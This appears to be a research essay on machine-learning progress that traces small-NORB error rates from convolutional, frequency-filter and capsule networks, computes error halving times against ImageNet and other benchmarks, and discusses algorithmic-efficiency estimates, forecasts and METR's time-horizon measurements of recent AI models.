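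A harmonic block first applies every wave pattern $\psi_{uv}$ to each incoming map $x_n$ and then adds up the responses with learned weights:

$$h = \sum_{n}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_{nuv}\,\frac{\psi_{uv} * x_n - \mu_{nuv}}{\sigma_{nuv}}$$

The star stands for convolution, and $\mu_{nuv}$ and $\sigma_{nuv}$ are the mean and standard deviation of each response over a batch of images. A 3×3 patch has nine wave patterns, so the block learns nine weights per incoming map, the same number as an ordinary 3×3 filter. Any 3×3 filter is a weighted sum of these patterns, so without the normalization the block could represent exactly the same filters as an ordinary layer, and only the training would differ. The normalization matters because gradual changes in brightness produce much stronger responses than fine detail, and a network can learn to ignore the weaker responses.

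| Network | Average error on small NORB | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary convolutional layers | 3.48% | ±0.50 |
| Frequency filters in the first layer, no normalization | 2.40% | ±0.39 |
| Frequency filters in the first layer, with normalization | 1.63% | ±0.19 |
| The same with a third layer and average pooling | 1.14% | ±0.20 |
| Frequency filters throughout | 1.10% | ±0.16 |

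Adding a third layer to the ordinary network hardly changed its error, which was 3.43% in the better of two versions. Nearly all the improvement came from using frequency filters in the first layer. Using them in the remaining layers lowered the error by only 0.04 points, or about 10 image pairs. As with the fixed contrast filters of 2011, the gain was mostly limited to NORB. On CIFAR-10, Ulicny and colleagues lowered a strong network's error only from 3.91% to 3.64%.

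They objected that the capsule network's 1.4% came from a different test procedure, because Hinton's group had shrunk the test images and averaged the answers for several crops. Heinsen's figures allow a fairer comparison, since the capsule network had an error rate of 1.8% with a single crop. A version of the frequency-filter network with fewer than 45,000 weights had an error rate of 1.64%, against 2.2% for a capsule network with 68,000, so capsules were not the only way to get good accuracy with few weights.

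The conventional network that Hinton's group used for comparison in the viewpoint test may have been a weak baseline. It had 4.2 million weights and a 5.2% error rate on the full test set. Ulicny and colleagues' ordinary network had a 3.48% error rate with 2.4 million weights, and the 2011 network had reached 2.53%. Nobody knows whether a stronger conventional network would have closed the gap on new angles.

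Ulicny and colleagues tested new lighting rather than new viewpoints, training on two of NORB's six lightings and testing on the other four. Their network did surprisingly badly at first because it relied too much on the average brightness of each patch. When they removed the flat pattern from the first layer, it did much better than the ordinary network.

| Lightings used for training | Ordinary network | Frequency filters | Ordinary, equal error on familiar light | Frequency filters, equal error on familiar light |
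|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 26.3% | 10.2% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Standard | 30.2% | 18.0% | 31.1% | 26.9% |
| Dark | 31.2% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 18.8% |

The last two columns compare networks at stages of training when they had about the same error rate under familiar light. The advantage then shrinks to between 1.4 and 4.2 points, so most of the gain under unfamiliar light seems to come from the network being better in general. Hinton's group made the same kind of correction before measuring the capsules' advantage, which counts in favour of the viewpoint result.

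### Heinsen's 99.1%

In 2019 Heinsen reported 99.1% accuracy (a 0.9% error rate) on small NORB with a new form of routing. The network has 272,000 weights, slightly fewer than the matrix capsule network, and trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 300.

Heinsen's network begins with six ordinary convolutional layers, which produce scores and 4×4 poses for 64 kinds of part at many positions. One round of routing combines these into 64 larger parts, and a second combines the larger parts into the five categories. The first round ignores where in the picture a part was found, so Heinsen adds two input maps that hold each pixel's horizontal and vertical position.

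The new element is the rule that decides whether an object is present. In the 2018 version, the activation depended on how compactly a cluster described its votes. Heinsen's rule counts what an object uses and what it leaves unused:

$$a_j = \sum_i \beta^{\text{use}}_{ij} D^{\text{use}}_{ij} - \sum_i \beta^{\text{ign}}_{ij} D^{\text{ign}}_{ij}$$

$D^{\text{use}}_{ij}$ is the share of part $i$ that object $j$ holds after routing, and $D^{\text{ign}}_{ij}$ is the share of the detected part that goes to other objects. Training finds the $\beta$ values. If the network clearly detects a wing and the wing's vote fits "airplane", the score for "truck" can fall because the wing is not routed to it.

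Heinsen also looked for signs that the poses behave as the theory says. As a toy's elevation or azimuth changed, the four rows of its pose matrix moved along smooth paths, in a way that Heinsen said "feels quite alien" compared with an ordinary rotation matrix. This shows that the capsules carry information about viewpoint. Heinsen did not withhold any angles from training, so the experiment doesn't test whether that information helps with new ones.

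It is also unclear how much the routing contributed to the 99.1%. Unlike the 2018 network, Heinsen's takes full-size images, which have nine times as many pixels, and trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Heinsen did not test the network with ordinary layers in place of the routing layers, and lists such comparisons as future work. The new network's lead over the frequency-filter network is 0.2 points, or about 50 image pairs, little more than the 0.16-point spread between the latter's runs. Heinsen's table gives one figure for the new network and no spread.

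### Losing track of the record

Researchers stopped keeping track of the best result on NORB and correcting each other's claims about it. Ulicny and colleagues list a 1.5% error rate on small NORB from a 2014 method by Rehn and Sprekeler, so McDonnell and Vladusich's 2.21% was not a record when they announced it in 2015. Heinsen compared the 99.1% accuracy with the matrix capsules as the previous best and left out the 1.10% error rate from the frequency filters.

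Lei, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *ConvBLS* that to their knowledge "no work attempts to perform classification tasks on NORB datasets using typical CNNs" (convolutional neural networks), so they trained some well-known designs themselves. They shrank the image pairs to 32×32 pixels and trained for 100 passes through the data, without adding altered copies of the images. The 2004 paper that introduced NORB had already used convolutional networks to classify its images.

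| Network | Error on small NORB | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, with rectified units | 12.5% | 4 minutes |
| AlexNet, three sizes | 7.0% to 8.8% | 10 to 58 minutes |
| 13-layer Oxford network | 3.5% | 1.2 hours |
| ResNet with 18, 34 or 50 layers | 5.0% to 6.0% | 3.5 to 11.8 hours |
| ConvBLS | 2.8% | 3 minutes |

ConvBLS, the team's own method, resembles McDonnell and Vladusich's. It groups small patches of the training images into clusters, uses the cluster centres as filters, adds a layer with random weights and solves for the output weights in one calculation. It was more accurate than all the others and faster than most, but its error rate was higher than the 2.53% reached in 2011.

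The table is more useful for comparing the well-known designs. ResNet-50 is far better than AlexNet on ImageNet, yet on these toys it did worse than the 13-layer Oxford network. LeNet-5 made almost twice as many mistakes as the similar 2004 network, which used the full-size pictures. Lei and colleagues also trained the standard networks without shifted images or contrast filters, which had made a large difference in 2011, so their figures probably understate how well those designs can do on NORB.

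The table below lists the figures for small NORB. They come from different procedures, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Year | Method | Error | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Convolutional network with contrast filters | 2.53% | Average of 100 networks |
| 2014 | Rehn and Sprekeler's method | 1.5% | As Ulicny and colleagues list it |
| 2015 | Fixed filters and one trained layer | 2.21% | Best of the settings tried |
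| 2017 | First capsule network of Hinton's group | 2.7% | As Heinsen lists it |
| 2018 | Matrix capsules | 1.8% | One crop per image pair |
| 2018 | Matrix capsules | 1.4% | Average over several crops |
| 2018 | Frequency filters | 1.10% | Average of repeated runs |
| 2019 | Heinsen's routing | 0.9% | One figure, no spread |
| 2023 | ConvBLS | 2.8% | One figure, no altered images |

*One-Shot Identification with different neural network approaches* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) uses small NORB, along with two other collections, for a different task. A network compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same thing, so there are two possible answers instead of five. Mohr and Frochte scored their networks by ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. If they divided NORB's pictures at random, views of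 the same toy would appear in both the training and test data, which the original split by toy prevents.

Mohr and Frochte compare two ways of feeding a pair of pictures to a network. Stacking the pictures like colour channels gave an accuracy of 98.36%, and placing them side by side gave 61.48%. The higher figure could be mistaken for a NORB record, but the passage does not name the database. Even if the database was NORB, the figure would not belong in the table above.

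### Reading the angle instead of the category

NORB's files record the azimuth and elevation of every picture as well as the category, and since 2019 researchers have also used these labels to test pretrained networks. Google's Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark measures how well a pretrained network adapts to 19 new tasks, with 1,000 labelled images for each. In two of the tasks, the network predicts which of 18 azimuths or 9 elevations a toy from small NORB was photographed from, information that an object classifier can ignore.

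In *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), Menglin Jia and colleagues ran these tasks on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches. It had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, into about 21,000 categories. The researchers tried training only a new last layer and, separately, retraining the whole network. Their own method, prompt tuning, leaves the network unchanged and adds a few learned vectors to the input of each layer, where attention mixes them with the vectors of the image patches.

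| Method | Azimuth, 18 options | Elevation, 9 options |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Training the last layer only | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Retraining the whole network | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Prompt tuning | 32.9% | 37.8% |

These are accuracies, so higher is better. They are far below the 99% that networks reach when they name the same toys, but the azimuth scores are hard to interpret because the toys' starting positions were arbitrary. If one training car faced the camera at 0 degrees and another at 140, the same view has two different labels. Even a program that perfectly detected which way a new car was facing could not work out its label without knowing the car's starting position.

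How much this matters depends on which toys are in the test. If the images come from NORB's usual split, none of the test toys appear in the training images. If the starting positions were also completely random, any program would be right on average for one view in 18, or 5.6%, however well it read directions. The accuracies of 25.7% and 32.9% are too high for that. A program that read directions perfectly would match the labels of one or two of the 25 test toys by chance, whereas 25.7% corresponds to more than six. Either toys of the same category often started in similar positions, which would make the labels partly predictable, or some toys appear in both the training and test images. In the second case, the network could learn each toy's starting position, and the flaw would largely disappear.

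The highest possible azimuth accuracy is therefore somewhere between 5.6% and 100%, and nobody can tell from the scores how close a network is to it. A fairer test would measure how well the network estimates the change in angle between two pictures of the same toy, because the toy's starting position would then cancel out.

The elevation scores are better evidence. With only the last layer trained, the network identified the elevation correctly 19.2% of the time, not far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Training on object categories rewards a network for giving the same answer from every angle, so it is unsurprising that a single linear layer can recover little about the angle. The higher scores for prompt tuning show that the frozen network still holds some of this information in a form that is harder to extract. Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the scoring, because neighbouring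 elevations differ by only 5 degrees and an answer of 35 degrees for a toy at 40 is marked as wrong as an answer of 70.

NORB was built to test whether a program can name an object from any angle. Computer-generated scenes such as those of Galella and colleagues now offer a much larger test of this. Galella's scenes use 2,618 objects, so one badly recognised object adds at most 0.04 percentage points to the error rate, about a hundredth of what one toy can add on small NORB.

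## What the size of the gains says about capability trends

Error rates on NORB and ImageNet come from different years and different kinds of picture, so a direct comparison means little. Halving times allow a rough one. On small NORB, the formula gives about the same value for 2004 to 2011 (left) as for 2011 to 2019 (right):

$$\frac{7 \ln 2}{\ln(6.6/2.53)} = \frac{4.85}{0.959} \approx 5.1 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{8 \ln 2}{\ln(2.53/0.9)} = \frac{5.55}{1.034} \approx 5.4 \text{ years}$$

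Top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017:

$$\frac{7 \ln 2}{\ln(28.2/2.25)} = \frac{4.85}{2.53} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

Taken at face value, ImageNet errors halved nearly three times as fast as NORB errors.

| Benchmark | Start | End | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small NORB | 6.6% (2004) | 2.53% (2011) | 5.1 years |
| Small NORB | 2.53% (2011) | 0.9% (2019) | 5.4 years |
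| Jittered-cluttered NORB | 16.7% (2004) | 2.70% (2012) | 3.0 years |
| MNIST | 0.7% (1998) | 0.4% (2003) | 6.2 years |
| MNIST | 0.4% (2003) | 0.23% (2012) | 11.3 years |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.21% (2012) | 6.43% (2015) | 3.7 years |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% (2015) | Below 1% (2020) | Under 1.9 years |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 28.2% (2010) | 25.8% (2011) | 7.8 years |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 25.8% (2011) | 2.25% (2017) | 1.7 years |
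| ImageNet, top-1, one network | 43.5% (2012) | 8.9% (2023) | 4.8 years |

The MNIST figures for 1998 and 2003 come from srconstantin's 2017 blog post *Performance Trends in AI*. The post gives 20 years for the second halving on MNIST, but that is the whole span since 1998.

Much of the gap between NORB and ImageNet comes from the scoring. NORB errors are top-1 errors, and ImageNet's top-1 error had a halving time of 4.8 years, about the same as NORB's. Top-5 error falls faster because a network that has narrowed a photograph down to five breeds of dog already counts as right. Slow progress in later years, when accuracy was nearing the 91.4% ceiling that wrong labels impose, lengthens the top-1 figure. But even between AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet of 2015, top-1 error fell only from 43.5% to 23.9%, a halving time of 3.5 years. (Deeper ResNets did somewhat better.)

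The error rate on small NORB appears to halve steadily every five years partly because the 2011 figure is an average over 100 networks, while the 2004 and 2019 figures are single results. Using the best of the 100 networks, which had an error rate of 1.72%, would make the halving time 3.6 years before 2011 and 8.6 years after it. The 2019 record is also fragile, because misclassifying one more toy from half its angles would have raised the error rate to 2.9%, above the 2011 figure.

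### Why 2012 stands out on only one benchmark

After AlexNet's win, the time it took for ImageNet error to halve fell from 7.8 years to 1.7 years. The small NORB series has no such break, mainly because it begins with a convolutional network. In the first NORB paper, published in 2004, that network's error was already 48% below the best template method's, a larger reduction than the 36% by which AlexNet cut the previous year's winning error on ImageNet.

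NORB had too few toys to be much use for the larger networks that came later, and researchers moved on. On jittered-cluttered NORB, the error rate halved every three years until 2012. The trend stopped when the large groups left, so halving times depend on researchers' interest in a benchmark as well as on their methods.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the 2012 ImageNet jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. That is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or about three years ahead of the earlier trend. The same calculation gives four years on the logarithm of the error rate and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and did not find one here on any of these scales. All three estimates are rough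 because the earlier rate comes from a single interval between two contests with slightly different categories.

### What forecasters expected

Grace finished a survey of progress in algorithms in December 2013, a year after AlexNet. Grace found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" across several kinds of machine learning, although improvement on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The survey also includes a 2012 quote from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote that the best software for vision and language tends to level off well below human ability, with important exceptions, and then improves extremely slowly.

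Davis later described in an email how work on a language task usually goes. A nearly trivial program sets a fairly high baseline, a medium amount of work gives a notable gain, and then huge amounts of data and heavy tuning give steadily smaller gains. One example was software that extracts facts from news stories. A graduate student's program got about 40% of the facts right in 1979, and systems 35 years later got around 65%. At that rate, the error rate halves about every 45 years, though Davis warned that the two numbers are not really comparable.

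This forecast was wrong for image classification. According to AI Impacts, programs took more than 14 years to match an unpractised person on ImageNet-style pictures and only three more to match a practised one. But Davis was right about the methods of the time, since entries with hand-designed features had stopped improving on ImageNet by 2012. The plateau ended because the winning team changed methods, which Davis could not have predicted from the scores. In the same email, he acknowledged Hinton's success as a startling improvement, though he said it came at a different vision contest.

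Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. Grace cites a 2012 claim by Roger Moore that word error rates for transcribed conversations seemed to be approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. By 2016, according to srconstantin, Microsoft had reached an error rate of 6.3% on a standard set of phone calls.

Grace's own finding holds up better because it is about percentage points. On ImageNet, the yearly gains after 2012 were 4.7, 5.0, 3.1, 0.6 and 0.7 points, and they had to shrink as the error neared zero. Grace also warned that any progress that slows on one measure speeds up on another. In machine translation, for example, a point gained at 90% accuracy probably makes the software more useful than a point gained at 30%. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* later added that observers had generally seen machine learning move faster by 2017, and that nobody had updated the survey's figures.

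In a January 2017 post, srconstantin made the mistake Grace had warned of and wrote that image recognition was slowing. After readers objected, srconstantin added a correction at the top. In a follow-up post the next month, srconstantin plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate on six image benchmarks and on ImageNet. An error rate that halves at regular intervals makes a straight line on such a plot. Most of the lines rose and several were clearly straight, with MNIST as the possible exception.

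The line through the winning errors of 2010 and 2016 gives 2.1% for 2017, close to the 2.25% that won that July's contest. Extended to 2023, the same line gives about 0.2%. Nobody ran a contest that could check this, but top-1 error was by then falling much more slowly than that, with the last two records 0.1 points apart. The claim that more computing would bring steady gains "at least for a while" was therefore sound. The January post also reported no clear sign that neural networks did better than the existing trend in language, but language models have since become the most capable AI systems.

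A theoretical argument explains why the lines should be roughly straight. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the finding that a network's average loss $L$ (how far its predictions are from the truth) falls as a small power of the training computation $C$. If a task takes $T$ separate steps, the chance of getting all of them right is about $e^{-LT}$, so for small errors

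$$\text{error} \approx LT = A\,T\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log\frac{1}{\text{error}} \approx \alpha \log C - \log(AT)$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If developers multiply their computing by the same factor every year, $\log C$ grows steadily and the error halves at regular intervals. It is expensive progress. With the value of $\alpha$ usual for language models, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much computing.

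### Holding accuracy fixed and counting the computing

Researchers can avoid choosing a scale for accuracy by measuring how much computing a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet's level, which was 79.1% top-5 accuracy in their own run. They trained public versions of well-known networks until each one reached that accuracy. To calculate the computing used, they multiplied the arithmetic per image by the number of images per pass and the number of passes.

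| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the training passes to match its accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet could reach that accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used. The requirement had therefore halved about five and a half times in seven years, or once every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Over the same period, chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, would have made the training 11 times cheaper.

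The 44-fold saving depends on details of training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the size of the weight updates often improved the newer networks' figures by two to four times. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think that 44 may be far too low as a measure of progress, because the count starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made. No earlier method had reached that accuracy, and scaling one up until it did might have taken an enormous amount of computing.

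Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took a statistical route. They collected published results for 124 image classifiers and fitted a formula in which top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is the product of two terms, one limited by computing and one by data:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{computing})$$

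$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.063 \ln(\text{images})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and computing and images are measured as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used. For AlexNet, the formula reduces to its constants and gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, close to the 63% that Erdil and Besiroglu record.

In the formula, each year of better methods adds 0.159 to $C$, the same gain as using $e^{0.159/0.154} \approx 2.8$ times as much computing. Better methods are therefore equivalent to doubling computing every $0.693 \times 0.154/0.159 = 0.67$ years, or eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of their data, the average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and ranges from much faster than Moore's law to about the same speed.

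*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) attributes about 45% of the overall gain in image classification accuracy to computing, 45% to better methods and 10% to data. To divide the credit, the study replaced the year, computing and data of an old network with those of a new one, one at a time in every possible order, and averaged the gain from each replacement. Methods contributed more in the early years, and scale became more important later. Between AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet, better methods accounted for 65% of the gain and computing for 35%. Between ResNeXt-101, a later relative of ResNet, and BiT-L, which learned from far more photographs, methods accounted for only 25%, computing for 50% and data for 25%.

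Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the fixed-accuracy approach because the answer depends on the accuracy chosen. By their formula, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure is less strange given that, with ImageNet's own training images and the methods of 2012, the formula's data term stays at 0.856, so no amount of computing could have reached 88%. Erdil and Besiroglu offer AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason Hernandez and Brown found a longer halving time of 16 months. But their formula still gives under eight months at that accuracy, so the choice of threshold explains little of the difference.

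More of the difference between the two estimates may come from their data. Hernandez and Brown reran old designs with modern software, which gave AlexNet some of the benefit of later improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu used the results as first published and attributed everything that improved over time to better methods.

Both estimates stop in 2022 or earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the same idea to language models and found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which agrees well with the figure for images. This agreement doesn't show that the pace has continued since these studies. They also leave out the computing a model uses while answering, which has contributed to recent gains in language models.

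### From a lower error rate to a claim about capability

People who cite ImageNet as evidence about AI in general usually leave some steps unstated. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Scores rose because classifiers became better at recognising objects, and not because researchers fitted them to one test.
2. The chosen scale measures how large the improvement was.
3. ImageNet is a fair sample of the tasks that researchers were working on.
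4. Progress on such tasks carries over to other abilities.

If all of them held, errors in AI as a whole would have been halving every 1.9 years.

Testing on the same photographs for years can raise scores without improving recognition. On ImageNet this seems to have mattered little up to 2017, because the organisers hid the test labels and the newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new photographs that Recht's team collected. Later gains are less certain to reflect better recognition, because the validation labels are public and classifiers can raise their scores by reproducing labels that are wrong. NORB's test labels are also public.

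The ceiling on accuracy is a bigger difficulty. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five percentage points. Measuring how long the error rate takes to halve fixes this, but only while the test labels are correct. It also gives odd results at the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 1% accuracy to 50% counts as only about one halving. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a system whose computing grows quickly and one whose computing grows slowly eventually shrinks to zero, so the closing gap on the chart is a property of the measure.

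In one example, two software engineers use AI. The first checks the program's work every few hours and cares how often it is right. That score has a maximum, so the expensive system's lead eventually disappears. The second wants to hand over ever longer jobs at a tolerable error rate, and keeps gaining from better systems. The value of halving an error rate also depends on the user. It matters a great deal to a company that pays someone to correct every misfiled photograph, and very little to someone sorting holiday pictures. A useful reply to the objection that accuracy has a ceiling would specify whose losses from errors the scale is meant to measure, which general claims about "AI progress" rarely do.

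The benchmark may also be a biased choice. ImageNet is famous because progress on it was dramatic, and a history that starts from famous benchmarks will find fast progress. Grace advises relying on problems that people singled out early, and on contests more than on retrospective studies. NORB fits this advice better than most benchmarks, because in 2004 nobody knew how it would turn out. Anyone who had chosen it then to track object recognition would have reported a halving time of five years and no break in 2012. ImageNet was a planned contest with a fixed date every year, so its scores are not cherry-picked, but the decision to use it as evidence is. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge the same bias in their own measurements, which cover only tasks with heavy investment and agreed progress. Grace thinks such a sample is still a useful guide to the high end, if readers treat it as one.

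The hardest objection to answer is that object recognition is a narrow task. A classifier that names 1,000 categories can't do anything else. In 2017, srconstantin quoted the researcher Miles Brundage, who said that the field had found general approaches for building narrow systems, not general systems. Scores on one task also predicted little about others. In a chart that the blog Second Thoughts discusses in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, speech recognition was already improving in 2013, but a reader could not have predicted from that curve that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

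Hernandez and Brown credit most of the gain in efficiency to techniques that are not specific to images, including normalization and residual connections. The transformer uses both techniques and now processes text as well as images. The 2012 ImageNet result was therefore good evidence that large networks trained on graphics processors would work on other problems with enough data, but poor evidence of how fast they would improve, because that depended on data and investment in each field. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed for the same performance fell 61-fold within three years, halving about every six months.

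### Benchmarks that fill up in months

Hernandez and Brown noticed in 2020 that programs were reaching human level on newer tests in less time, taking 15 years on MNIST, seven on ImageNet and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Scores on two recent tests have risen faster than ImageNet scores did.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many academic fields. The best score in the original paper, by Phan and colleagues in early 2025, was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%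 with tools.

| Benchmark | Start | End | Time taken | Halving time of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | 28.2% error | 2.25% error | 7 years | 23 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% error | 25.8% error | 22 months | 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 99% error | 29.7% error | 8 months | 4.6 months |

These rows cover different stages of progress. Both new tests now have error rates close to the one at which the ImageNet contest began. Their makers also chose tasks that existing models failed. Phan and colleagues, for instance, dropped questions that the models of the time could already answer, so the low first scores were partly by design. ImageNet's categories came from an English dictionary and were not filtered this way.

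The newer results are also more impressive because they come from general-purpose models. Every ImageNet winner trained on more than a million labelled examples of the task the contest scored, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can each take either test, write software or classify photographs. Developers can still train on similar puzzles and questions, and the 30-point difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups shows how much scores depend on the test conditions. But the objection that a benchmark only tests a system built for it is much weaker than it was in 2017.

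### Measuring the length of tasks

A benchmark that fills up in a year gives only a short trend, and its scores don't connect to those of its replacement. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tries to solve this by measuring tasks in human working time. Its researchers pay skilled people to do a range of tasks and record how long each one takes. They then run AI models on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, the chance that a model succeeds is roughly

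$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The number $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which $p$ is one half. One horizon can summarise results from easy and hard collections, and unlike accuracy it has no upper limit.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tested 11 leading models released since 2019 on tasks that take people from a few seconds to several hours. The length of task the models could complete doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, models would be able to complete a month of software work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or by early 2027 at the faster pace of the most recent year.

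Progress has been closer to the faster estimate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about one hour in March 2025. At that pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found a speed-up in three of four measures. It attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

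Tasks can be arbitrarily long, but any given set of tasks can only measure time horizons up to a limit. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model passes nearly all of them, its horizon is hard to estimate from the data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has to keep adding longer tasks and paying people to complete them, which gets expensive when each attempt takes a week or a month.

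Critics also object to the threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliability, and that the 80% version of the chart looks much less dramatic. Under the formula, success at 80% requires $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so if $\beta$ were 1, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to under seven hours. But METR finds similar growth at both thresholds, so the choice changes the level far more than the trend.

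The realism of the tasks is a more serious problem. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists METR's own caveats: a program can score every task automatically, none involves working with others, and mistakes during a task have little consequence. OpenAI's records of its own work, in *Research acceleration* (2026), give a lower estimate. Agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The ratio is approximate because the models and the ways of judging success differ. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap between benchmark charts and real work is widening.

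OpenAI's success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Grace had predicted this unevenness in 2013, writing that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones. METR has since added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI in one of these tasks, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.
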